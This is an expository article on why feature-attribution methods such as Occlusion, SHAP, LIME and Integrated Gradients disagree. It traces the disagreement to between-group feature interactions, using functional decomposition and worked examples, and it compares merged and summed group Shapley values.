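# Between-group interactions and disagreement among feature attributions

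## Attribution scores, feature groups and interactions

An attribution method scores how much each feature of an input, or each group of features, contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table, such as a loan applicant's income and age. Engineers and auditors use the scores to check what a trained model relies on, since the inner workings of a neural network are hard to read. Different methods often give different scores for the same model and input, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) trace this problem to interactions between groups of features, which are parts of the output that depend on several groups at once and so cannot be credited to any one group alone.

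Suppose a user gives the image classifier ResNet-18 a photograph of a dog behind a fence and wants to know whether the model's score for the class "dog" relies on the background. Laberge and Ahmad ask the same question in their slides about a picture with a fence and branches. The user divides the photograph into square patches and runs two methods. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. ArchAttribute starts from a blank image, uncovers one patch at a time and records how far the score rises. If Occlusion gives its highest attribution scores to patches on the dog's face and ArchAttribute gives its highest to patches of fence, the user has two conflicting answers.

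The two maps alone can't show which one is correct. Both can be computed without error, and nobody has a list of true contributions to check them against for a real photograph and a trained network. Choosing the map that looks more sensible is risky, because the user hoped to catch a classifier that relies on fences, and the odd-looking map is the one that would reveal it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, since each computes a different quantity under different assumptions. This applies to the dog example because covering a patch and uncovering it are different experiments, and a network can respond differently to each.

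Averaging the maps does not reliably help. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) ran ten attribution methods on ResNet-18, ranked the patches of each photograph and masked the 20 top-ranked ones. On their performance measure, where a lower score after masking means a better ranking, a simple average of the methods scored 0.37 and the best single method scored 0.34. Combinations of rankings that they had first filtered to fit a statistical assumption did better, at 0.30 to 0.32. But picking the best method this way requires a faithfulness metric, which is meant to measure how well attribution scores predict the model's response to changed inputs, and Laberge and Ahmad find that these metrics also disagree with one another.

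### How researchers first measured the disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. It bothered them when two methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not much mind differences in the raw scores, since the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures, including the share of top features that two methods have in common and rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

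They then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a table of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On news text, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. A second study asked 25 practitioners, 12 of them from the first round, to choose between conflicting explanations. Of these, 86% either used ad hoc rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve such conflicts, and a common reason for preferring a method was its theory or its publication date. The samples are small and were recruited through company and university mailing lists, so they are weak evidence of how common disagreement is across the profession, but they do show that people who encounter it have no principled way to resolve it.

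### Why users group features

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) point out in *H-Sets* that what an image shows often arises from pixels together rather than in isolation. Pixel scores are also too numerous to read one by one, since a 224 by 224 photograph, a usual input size for ResNet-18, has 50,176 pixels. Xu and colleagues therefore use patch scores, which hold less detail than pixel scores but are much easier for people to interpret.

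Grouping features also reduces computation. A set of d features has 2^d subsets, and some scores depend on the model's output for all of them. The best known is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing it exactly takes 2^d evaluations. This is easy for the seven features of COMPAS, which have 128 subsets, but twenty features have about a million. Cutting the photograph into patches of 14 by 14 pixels leaves 256 patches with about 10^77 subsets, so the user still has to estimate the value. The exact calculation becomes manageable only with a dozen or so large groups, since twelve groups have 4,096 subsets.

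A partition divides the features into groups, with each feature in exactly one group. In images, the groups are usually patches or superpixels. A patch is a group of neighbouring pixels, usually a square in a fixed grid. Segmentation algorithms such as QuickShift group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels. The grid is the same whatever the image shows, so a patch boundary may cut through a dog's eye. Superpixels tend to follow visible edges, but the classifier does not necessarily use pixels of similar colour together. In a table, a user might group related columns, such as latitude and longitude.

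Krishna and colleagues report one result that seems relevant to grouping. For ResNet-18, two methods that scored whole image segments, LIME and KernelSHAP, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two methods that scored single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the methods changed along with the features. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked images. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both use the slope of the output, also consistently disagreed on tabular data, which has no pixels. A fair test would keep the methods fixed and change only the partition.

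### Absent features and the function v(S)

Covering a patch means putting something in its place, because most models need a value for every feature. The baseline is the input, or distribution of inputs, whose values replace the features treated as absent. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three common choices:

- a single fixed input, such as an all-black image, an average image or a blurred copy of the photograph;
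- values drawn from the data without regard to the features still present (the marginal distribution);
- values drawn from the data so as to fit the features still present (the conditional distribution).

The simplest baseline is a fixed one, which should convey an "absence of signal", according to Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) in *How does this interaction affect me?* No image does this perfectly. If the baseline is black and a patch of the dog's nose is also black, covering the patch changes nothing, so Occlusion scores it zero even if the classifier depends heavily on black noses. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduces the COMPAS comparison, finds disagreement again, and also warns that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

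Drawing replacements from the data avoids relying on one arbitrary image. However, marginal draws can combine values that never occur together, so the model has to produce outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data. Conditional draws avoid this problem but are harder to estimate. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that, with conditional draws, correlated features can cause disagreement among attributions even where the model has no interactions.

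Once the baseline is fixed, one function describes everything that covering and uncovering can reveal. Let f be the model, x the input, b the baseline and N the set of all features. For any subset S of N, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present:

v(S) = f(values from x for the features in S, values from b for all others)

If the baseline is a distribution, v(S) is the average output over draws from it. When no features are present, v(∅) = f(b), and when all are present, v(N) = f(x). Most attribution methods are designed to divide the difference v(N) − v(∅) among the features. The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is the payoff that a coalition S of players can secure by itself. If the features are partitioned into groups, the players are the groups, so all the pixels of an image patch, for example, enter or leave together.

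### An output with no single owner

The smallest example of the difficulty has two features. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The four values of v are:

- v(∅) = 0 × 0 = 0
- v({1}) = 1 × 0 = 0
- v({2}) = 0 × 1 = 0
- v({1, 2}) = 1 × 1 = 1

In the product x₁x₂, neither feature has an effect alone, but together they produce an output of 1, and removing either one reduces it to 0. Scoring each feature 0 matches its effect alone but leaves the output unexplained. Scoring each feature 1 matches the drop in output when it is removed, but the scores add up to 2. Scoring each feature one half gives the right total, but the equal split is a convention, because no particular half of the product belongs to x₁. Different methods give different scores here because they follow different rules.

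For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, with the same input and baseline, each feature adds 1 to the output whether or not the other is present, so the attribution is not in dispute. The product is harder because the effect of one feature depends on the other. Tsang and colleagues give an example with images, where a classifier assigns a high probability to "cat" if the ear, the nose and the fur are all present. They define a function as having an interaction among a set of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature of the set. In x₁x₂ + x₃, for instance, x₁ and x₂ interact with each other, but x₃ interacts with neither.

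### The functional decomposition

A functional decomposition expresses a model as a sum of terms, each depending on one subset of the features, and can be used to measure how much of an output comes from interactions. For three features, it has a constant, three terms for single features (the main effects), three for pairs and one for the triple. An interaction term depends on two or more features and cannot be written as a sum of terms that each depend on fewer of them.

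The terms follow from v by a recursion that starts with the empty set and works upwards. Write m(S) for the term of subset S at the input x:

m(∅) = v(∅)

m(S) = v(S) − the sum of m(T) over every subset T of S other than S itself

Each step takes the output with S present and subtracts everything that smaller subsets already account for. For a single feature this gives m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair it gives

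m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

which is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product above, while both main effects are 0. Game theorists know the numbers m(S) as Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call the passage from v to m the Möbius transform. Fumagalli and colleagues show that these are the same numbers as the terms of the functional decomposition at x. Given v, only one set of terms has the property that v(S) equals the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S, including S itself.

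The function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, from Fumagalli and colleagues, illustrates the recursion. At the input (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0), the values are as follows.

| Features present, S | Output v(S) | Term m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 |

The recursion recovers each term of the formula from outputs alone, so it also works for a neural network whose formula nobody could read.

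If features 1 and 2 form one group and feature 3 forms another, x₁x₂ is a within-group interaction, because all its features lie in the same group. It goes to the first group without dispute. Only x₁x₂x₃ is a between-group interaction, with features in more than one group, and its amount of 1 must be divided between the groups. If the user instead groups features 2 and 3 and leaves feature 1 by itself, both products are between-group interactions and the amount in dispute is 2, even though the model, input and baseline are the same.

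The baseline matters as well. For any baseline (b₁, b₂), the product splits into

x₁x₂ = b₁b₂ + b₂(x₁ − b₁) + b₁(x₂ − b₂) + (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

where the last term is the interaction. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), all of the output is interaction. With baseline (½, ½), each of the four terms is ¼. With baseline (1, 0), the interaction vanishes and feature 2 gets the whole output, since feature 1 already has its final value. The input has a similar influence. Take the function that returns x₁ + x₂ when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, a common building block of neural networks, with baseline (0, 0). Its interaction term is 0 at (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1). So an interaction term measures something about a model at one input against one baseline, and a zero there does not prove that the model is additive elsewhere.

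Interactions also occur in trained models, and they can change the sign of a score. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Adding only the word "but" to the baseline makes the output more negative. Removing "but" from the complete sentence also makes the output more negative, so its contribution is positive by that test. The sign changes because "but" has strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

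### The methods that recur

Most research on disagreement compares some of the eight methods below. The first five calculate their scores from values of v. With the same baseline and partition, they therefore use the same function, but differ in which of its values they use and how they combine them. In the formulas, G is a group and N∖G is everything except G.

- ArchAttribute adds one group to the baseline and takes the change in output, v(G) − v(∅), as its score.
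- Occlusion removes one group from the complete input and takes the loss, v(N) − v(N∖G).
- SHAP estimates Shapley values: it averages the change in output that a group makes on joining the baseline, over all the orders in which the groups could join.
- LIME masks random sets of groups, fits a weighted linear model to the resulting outputs and uses the coefficients as scores.
- RISE also masks groups at random, and scores each group by the average output over the masks that leave it visible.
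- Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that the feature has moved.
- Partial dependence (PDP), for tabular data, holds a feature at a chosen value and averages the output while the other features take values from the dataset.
- Permutation importance (PFI), also for tabular data, shuffles one column of the table and records how much the model's prediction error grows.

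## Algebra: how each method divides an interaction that crosses groups

ArchAttribute, Occlusion, SHAP, LIME and RISE all calculate their scores from values of v, and every value of v is a sum of the terms m(T). Each score is therefore a weighted sum of the same terms, and two methods can differ only in the weights. An example small enough to work out by hand makes them easy to follow:

f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₄ + 6x₂x₃ + 12x₁x₂x₃

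The input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, so the output rises from 0 to 24. Each summand is one term of the decomposition: m({1}) = 1, m({2}) = 2, m({4}) = 3, m({2, 3}) = 6 and m({1, 2, 3}) = 12. All other terms are 0. Feature 3 has no main effect and influences the output only through the two products.

### A game between groups

Suppose a user puts features 1 and 2 in group A and features 3 and 4 in group B. Each group enters or leaves as a whole, so only four of the sixteen values of v still matter: v(∅) = 0, v(A) = 3, v(B) = 3 and v(N) = 24. These four values define a new game with two players. Applying the recursion for m to this game gives a main effect of 3 for each group and an interaction of 24 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 18.

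The 18 is 6 + 12, the sum of the two products that use features from both groups. The same thing happens with any model and any partition. Say that a term touches a group if it depends on at least one feature in that group. When only the groups in some set U are present, the output is the sum of all terms that touch no group outside U. Now sort these terms into bins according to exactly which groups they touch. Every term falls into one bin, and the output for U is the sum of the bins that belong to subsets of U. Only one set of numbers has this property, so the bin totals must be the interaction terms of the game between groups:

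M(U) = the sum of m(T) over every T that touches all the groups in U and no others

In the new game, a group's main effect includes all of its within-group interactions. The order of a between-group interaction is the number of groups it involves, not the number of features. For example, the term 12x₁x₂x₃ depends on three features from two groups, so it is a pairwise interaction.

Treating groups of features as players predates the work on disagreement. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) does this for groups of statistically dependent features and proves that such grouping makes scores calculated with marginal draws more stable.

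### One formula and four weights

With a suitable scaling, the score of a group G has the same form for all five methods:

score(G) = the sum of m(T) over every non-empty T inside G, plus the sum of w(k) × m(T) over every T that touches G and at least one other group

Here k is the number of groups that T touches, including G, and w(k) is a weight that depends on the method.

ArchAttribute calculates v(G) − v(∅). The value v(G) contains the constant and the terms inside G, and subtracting v(∅) removes the constant. No between-group interaction appears, so its weight is 0 and the score is the pure effect of G.

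Occlusion calculates G's score as v(N) − v(N∖G). The first value includes every term, and the second includes only the terms that don't involve G. The difference is the sum of all terms that involve G, each with weight 1, so G's score includes the full effect of any interaction between G and other groups.

SHAP adds the groups to the baseline one at a time. An interaction term among k groups appears in the output only when the last of them is added, and that group gets the whole term. Each of the k groups is equally likely to be last in a random order, so each gets 1/k of the term on average. Laberge (2024) explains in *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment* that another method, Breakdown, uses a single order instead of averaging. In the example, adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 3 a score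 of 18, while the order 3, 2, 1, 4 gives them scores of 13 and 0.

The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, includes each other group independently with probability 1/2, without using an order. The score of G is the average change in output when G joins. A term touching k groups, including G, contributes to this change only if the other k − 1 groups are all present, which has probability 1/2^(k−1).

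| Rule | Methods | Weight for k groups | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | ArchAttribute, PDP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | LIME and RISE, under conditions given below | 1/2^(k−1) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Shapley value | SHAP | 1/k | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Full effect | Occlusion, PFI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The methods in the four rows differ in how much of the rest of the input is present when they test a group. If each other group is independently present with probability p, an interaction spanning k groups gets the weight p^(k−1). Setting p to 0 gives the pure effect, ½ gives the Banzhaf value and 1 gives the full effect. Averaging p^(k−1) over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/k, the Shapley weight.

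PDP and PFI have the same weights as ArchAttribute and Occlusion, respectively, but use a baseline drawn from the data. PDP measures the effect of a feature by itself, up to a constant, and PFI measures the effect of removing it from a complete row.

In the example, the four rules give these scores:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum | A = {1, 2} | B = {3, 4} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
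| Pure effect | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Banzhaf value | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Full effect | 13 | 20 | 18 | 3 | 54 | 21 | 21 | 42 |

Feature 4 interacts with no other feature and scores 3 under every rule. Yet it ranks first by pure effect and last by the remaining three rules, because the other features' scores change from rule to rule. Conflicts of this kind bothered the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed.

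With the two groups, the rankings no longer conflict, because A and B tie under every rule. The amounts still range from 3 to 21. The full effects add up to 42, which is 18 more than the output, because each includes the whole interaction. The Banzhaf and Shapley values coincide, as they always do with two groups.

All the interactions in this example are positive, so full effects exceed pure effects. When features are redundant, their interaction is negative and the order reverses. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the dog's face or body is visible and 0 if neither is. Each part has a main effect of 1, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. ArchAttribute gives each part a score of 1 and SHAP gives each ½. Occlusion gives each 0, because covering one part leaves the other visible, so its map could be blank over the whole dog.

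### When LIME and RISE give Banzhaf values

Laberge and Ahmad describe the weights of LIME and RISE as Banzhaf-like. How accurate this description is depends on how each method draws and weights its masks and, for RISE, also on the scale of the scores.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) explains that LIME first splits a photograph into superpixels, using QuickShift by default. LIME's features are therefore already groups, and k is the number of superpixels. Laberge proves a formula for the coefficients of LIME's linear model in the simplest case, where each group is visible with probability p independently of the others and all masks have equal weight. The coefficient of G, multiplied by 1 − p, equals the average output over masks that show G minus the average output over all masks.

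Equivalently, the coefficient is the average output with G visible minus the average output with G hidden. A term that involves G and k − 1 other groups adds m(T) to the output when all k are visible and nothing when G is hidden, so its weight in the coefficient is p^(k−1). With p = ½, LIME's coefficients equal the Banzhaf values.

LIME normally also gives more weight to masks that are closer to the complete input. This is why Fumagalli and colleagues say their framework relates to LIME but does not fully cover it. The simplest such weighting multiplies a mask's weight by a constant c for each hidden group, which has the same effect as raising p from ½ to 1/(1 + c). With c = ½, p becomes ⅔, and an interaction between two groups gets a weight of ⅔ instead of ½. LIME gets closer to Occlusion as the weighting favors nearly complete inputs more strongly.

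Other weightings make the presence of one group depend on the presence of the others, so no single p describes them. Suppose f = x₁x₂, with a third feature that the model ignores, and we fit the linear model with equal weight to the seven masks that leave at least one feature visible. The ignored feature gets a coefficient of ⅛, but it would get 0 with all eight masks. KernelSHAP uses the Shapley kernel, a weighting that makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey note that LIME's scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to v(N) − v(∅), only with this kernel.

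RISE needs a change of scale as well, because its average over the masks that show a group includes terms that have nothing to do with the group. For independent masks the algebra gives:

RISE score = average output over all masks + (1 − p) × the sum of p^(k−1) × m(T) over every T that touches the group

In the example with p = ½ and no grouping, the average output over all masks is 6 and the RISE scores are 8, 10, 9 and 7.5. Subtracting 6 and doubling gives the Banzhaf values, 4, 8, 6 and 3. The ranking does not change, so raw RISE scores are enough for a user who only needs the order of the patches. But a fifth feature that the model ignored would have a raw RISE score of 6, although its Banzhaf value would be 0. The formula assumes that each mask switches whole groups on or off, so it does not apply to masks that have soft edges or cut through a patch.

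### Integrated Gradients follows a path

Integrated Gradients has no row in the table of weights because it isn't computed from v. Laberge derives it by cutting the line from the baseline to the input into many short steps. Over a very short step the model is almost linear, so the change in output can be divided by giving each feature the model's slope in that feature multiplied by the change in the feature's value. A feature's score is the sum of its shares over all the steps, and as the steps get shorter, the total of the scores approaches f(x) − f(b).

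On the straight line in the example, all four features have the same value t, which runs from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x₃ is 6t + 12t², and its average, 3 + 4 = 7, is the score for x₃. The other three scores are 5, 9 and 3, so Integrated Gradients gives every feature the same score as SHAP.

They agree because no feature in this function has a power higher than one. For f = x₁²x₂, with the same kind of input and baseline, Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂, while SHAP gives each of them ½. The values of v are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the same as for x₁x₂, so no rule that uses only v can distinguish the two functions. Integrated Gradients can distinguish them because it also uses the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the model's behaviour on half-faded pixels helps the user understand the prediction.

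How Integrated Gradients divides x₁x₂ also depends on the choice of a straight-line path. If the path instead raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂, all of the output goes to x₂. Laberge cites later work by Lerma and Lucas showing that other paths also have a set of desirable properties that defenders of Integrated Gradients once argued was unique to that method.

The method scores individual pixels rather than patches because each slope is taken with respect to a single number in the input. All pixels change a little at every step, so a patch is never absent while the others are present. The user must add up the pixel scores afterwards to get a score for a patch, as Tsang and colleagues suggest for sets of features. For a version that averages over many baselines, Laberge writes the score as a main effect plus a correction, which is zero if the feature doesn't interact with any others.

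### Who proved what

Three papers developed the formula. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) studied how PDP, SHAP and PFI score single features in tabular data. They wrote all three methods in terms of one functional decomposition, with the weights 0, 1/k and 1 respectively. They proved that the average squared distance between the scores of any two of these methods is 0 if the model is additive, so if the scores differ, the model has interactions.

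One of their examples shows how large the difference can be. The model returns feature a if a third feature, the switch, is at least 0, and returns feature b otherwise. The features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The average output is 0 whatever the value of the switch, so PDP gives the switch an importance of 0, the same as a feature the model never uses. PFI gives it an importance of 1/6, the same as a and b.

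Laberge and colleagues' theorem covers only disagreement measured by numerical distance, since guarantees about rankings are very hard to prove. It also uses a slightly modified PFI, defined as the average squared full effect. In the thesis, Laberge shows that if the true labels equal the model's output plus independent noise, the usual PFI is the sum of two such averages, one over real rows and one over rows with the feature shuffled. Interactions still count in full in the usual PFI, but its scale differs, and for an additive model it is twice as large as the modified version.

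Fumagalli and colleagues covered many more methods a year later. They introduced the names pure, partial and full effect, and proved which weighted sum of the terms m(T) each one equals. The Shapley value is the partial effect of a single feature. Their theorem holds for a fixed baseline, marginal draws and conditional draws. It also covers joint effects, which are the scores of whole groups. ArchAttribute is a pure joint effect, and patch-wise Occlusion is a full joint effect.

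They also found a large gap between pure and full effects in a trained tree-based model of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mostly because of interactions with latitude and longitude. Someone who looked only at pure effects would conclude that the model hardly uses income.

A joint effect treats one group as a unit and the remaining features as individuals. Grouping the remaining features as well would not change pure or full effects, but it can change an equal split. If the example also contained the product x₁x₃x₄, group A would get a third of it, because features 3 and 4 would count separately. If features 3 and 4 also formed a group, A would get half.

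Laberge and Ahmad closed this gap by letting a partition group all the features at once. Their theorem expresses every attribution they study as the within-group effects plus the between-group terms, with weights that depend on the method. For a single fixed partition this is a modest step, since Laberge's thesis had already treated a 4 by 4 patch of pixels as one feature. But the formula keeps the original terms m(T), so a user can compare two partitions and see which interactions still cause disagreement under each.

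### Is one of the weights right?

The best-known argument is for the Shapley value. Fumagalli and colleagues repeat the classical result that it is the only score with four properties:

- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.
- Symmetry: two players that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.
- Dummy: a player that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
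- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

The proof starts with a game whose only non-zero term, m(T), touches k groups. Every other group gets 0 by the dummy property. The k groups are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry. These scores add up to m(T) by efficiency, so each of the k groups gets m(T)/k. Every game is a constant plus a sum of single-term games, so the result extends to all games by linearity.

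Pure effects, Banzhaf values and full effects satisfy the three properties in the proof other than efficiency, so efficiency is the only property that separates 1/k from these alternatives in the table. Someone who gives up symmetry but keeps efficiency can use Breakdown with any order.

Users sometimes need efficiency. Laberge describes a fairness audit in which a model's average output differs between two demographic groups and the auditor wants to divide the difference among the features. Scores that add up to 54 don't divide a difference of 24.

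The Shapley value is less useful for predicting what an intervention would do. In the example, adding x₃ changes the output by 0 if x₂ is absent, by 6 if x₂ is present without x₁, and by 18 if both are present. The Shapley value of 7 averages these changes and equals none of them. A user who wants to know the effect of removing x₃ from the complete input needs the value 18.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that symmetry and the dummy property suit image pixels badly, because a pixel's contribution depends on its location and its neighbours. Its example is a group of pixels that is necessary even though no single pixel in it has a marginal effect. If taken strictly, this example fails as an objection to the dummy property, which applies only to a pixel that changes nothing in any coalition. If every pixel in the group were like that, adding them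 one by one would change nothing, so the group could not be necessary.

The proposed remedy is to state the properties for groups instead of pixels. That is reasonable for someone who wants scores for whole objects, but it makes the choice of groups more important, because two groups split their interaction equally even if one has a single pixel and the other has a thousand.

The four properties also do not determine v. Laberge works through a linear model with two correlated features and no interactions. A feature the model ignores has a Shapley value of 0 with marginal draws, but generally has a non-zero value with conditional draws because it carries information about the feature the model uses. Both sets of scores satisfy all four properties for their own version of v.

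Supporters of the pure effect instead aim to isolate a set of features from its context. Tsang and colleagues designed ArchAttribute to do this. In the phrase "not very bad", for example, they want the effect of "very bad" without the influence of "not". One property they list for their method is that if a model is a sum of functions of separate sets of features, each set should get the value of its own function. But such a model has no interactions between the sets, so Occlusion and SHAP also satisfy this property when the sets are the players.

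The axioms do not single out one weight for every purpose, so it is sensible to choose the weight according to what the user wants to know. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) takes a similar view of faithfulness, treating it as dependent on what an explanation is taken to claim about the model. In their guide for practitioners, Fumagalli and colleagues ask users to decide whether interactions should influence the scores not at all, partially or fully. The amount of computation may also matter, because a pure or full effect requires two values of v per group, while exact Shapley values require all values of v.

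Laberge and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that PDP, SHAP and PFI are trustworthy only when they agree. The reason given in the thesis is that people use the scores to make decisions, and may conclude from one method that a model is racially biased and from another that it is not. They are right that a user who runs one method without knowing the weight it gives to interactions can be badly misled. But 3 and 21 are both correct statements about group A, and a user who has both numbers also knows that A takes part in 18 units of interaction, which the Shapley value of 12 alone does not show.

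The choice of weight can determine whether an audit detects that a model uses a feature. Feature 3 has a pure effect of 0, and the dog's face in the redundant classifier has a full effect of 0, even though each model uses the feature. An auditor who wants to rule out that a model relies on race should therefore check at least the pure and full effects.

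## Algebra and simulation: grouping features before or after scoring them

There are two ways to calculate Shapley values for groups of features. The merged score treats each group as a single player from the start. The summed score is the total of the Shapley values calculated for the individual features in a group. In the four-feature example, with groups A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}, the merged scores are 12 and 12. The single-feature values are 5, 9, 7 and 3, so the summed scores are 14 and 10. Two analysts using the same model, baseline and partition could therefore report different "Shapley values of the groups".

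Both scores are in use. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) recommends the merged score, largely because it is faster to compute. Its main practical example is a random forest that predicts car insurance claims from 23 features in three groups: personal information, track record and car information. Merged scores require 8 values of v per prediction, compared with about 8.4 million for single-feature scores.

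Summed scores are convenient when groups overlap. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, scored the genes that a neural network used to predict Alzheimer's disease, then added up the scores within known biological pathways. A gene can belong to several pathways, so the method has to correct the sums for double counting. Integrated Gradients allows only summed scores, so comparing it with patch-wise SHAP means comparing summed scores with merged ones. In the four-feature example, that difference alone produces summed scores of 14 and 10 but merged scores of 12 and 12.

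### Where the gap comes from

Take one term of the decomposition, with features u and value m(u), and let k be the number of groups it touches. Each of its |u| features gets an equal share of the term in its Shapley value. Group A contains |u∩A| of these features, so A's summed score includes the fraction |u∩A|/|u| of the term. The merged score includes the fraction 1/k. Subtracting one from the other gives

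summed score of A − merged score of A = the sum of m(u) × (|u∩A|/|u| − 1/k) over every u that touches A

In other words, the summed score divides a term in proportion to the number of features each group contributes, and the merged score divides it equally among the groups. Some typical cases:

| Features of the term | Share of A, summed | Share of A, merged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| all in A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
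| one in A, one in another group | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| one in A, one in each of two other groups | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| two in A, one in another group | 2/3 | 1/2 | +1/6 |
| one in A, two in another group | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| two in A, one in each of two other groups | 1/2 | 1/3 | +1/6 |

In the example, only 12x₁x₂x₃ contributes to the gap. A contains two of that term's three features, so the gap is 12 × 1/6 = 2 for A and −2 for B. The product 6x₂x₃ also crosses the groups, but it has one feature from each, so it adds nothing to the gap.

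A gap therefore requires a between-group interaction with unequal numbers of features from the groups it involves. Even then, the contributions of several terms can cancel. Adding −12x₁x₂x₄ to the example would return the gap to 0.

In images, interacting pixels are probably usually split unequally between groups. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog's eye from ten pixels, all of which must be visible, and a grid line leaves nine of them in one patch and one in the next. Summing the pixels' scores gives the two patches 0.9 and 0.1 of the effect, while merging the pixels before scoring gives them half each. Covering either patch stops the classifier from recognising the eye, which supports the equal split. Someone who reads the map as showing where the eye is would prefer 0.9 and 0.1.

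The same derivation works for the other weights w from the previous section, with w(1) = 1, and the bracket becomes |u∩A| × w(|u|) − w(k). For Occlusion every weight is 1, so the sum includes a within-group interaction once for each of its features, while the merged score includes it once. For ArchAttribute the sum omits within-group interactions. Of the four rules, only the Shapley value has no gap from within-group interactions. Adding single-pixel Occlusion scores to get a patch score is therefore a worse approximation than adding Shapley values. In the example, the Occlusion sum gives A a score of 33 instead of 21.

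### The groupShapley theorem

Jullum and colleagues prove that merged and summed scores are equal under two conditions:

- The model is groupwise additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions that each use the features of one group only.
- The groups are statistically independent of one another.

Under these conditions, the effect of adding a feature of A does not depend on which features of other groups are present. The Shapley values of A's features therefore depend only on A's function, and by efficiency they add up to the total change in that function. If A joins as a block, it adds this total to every coalition, so its merged score also equals that total.

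The proof needs independence because Jullum and colleagues draw the missing features conditionally on the known ones. Suppose a model returns x₃, and x₁ and x₂ are copies of x₃. For the input being explained, x₃ is 1, and its average over the data is 0. Knowing any one feature reveals the output, so v(S) is 1 for every non-empty S and each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓. For the group {1, 2}, the summed score is ⅔ and the merged score is ½. The model has no interactions, but v has a three-way term of 1, and the formula correctly gives the gap between the two scores as ⅙.

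With a fixed baseline or marginal draws, a groupwise additive model gives a v without between-group terms, so the first condition is enough by itself. It is stricter than necessary, because a product of one feature from each of two groups violates it without causing a gap. Jullum and colleagues describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and as rarely met in practice.

### The groupShapley simulations

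To see what happens when the conditions fail, Jullum and colleagues simulated ten features from a Gaussian distribution, with the same correlation of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9 between every pair. They split the features either into three groups of 4, 4 and 2 or into five pairs. Three of their six models had a linear base. One of these had no interactions, one added products of features within groups, and one added products of features between groups. The other three models had a sum of cosines as the base and used the nonlinear function h(a, b) = ab + ab² + a²b for any interactions. For 100 test inputs, the researchers calculated both scores and averaged the absolute difference over the groups.

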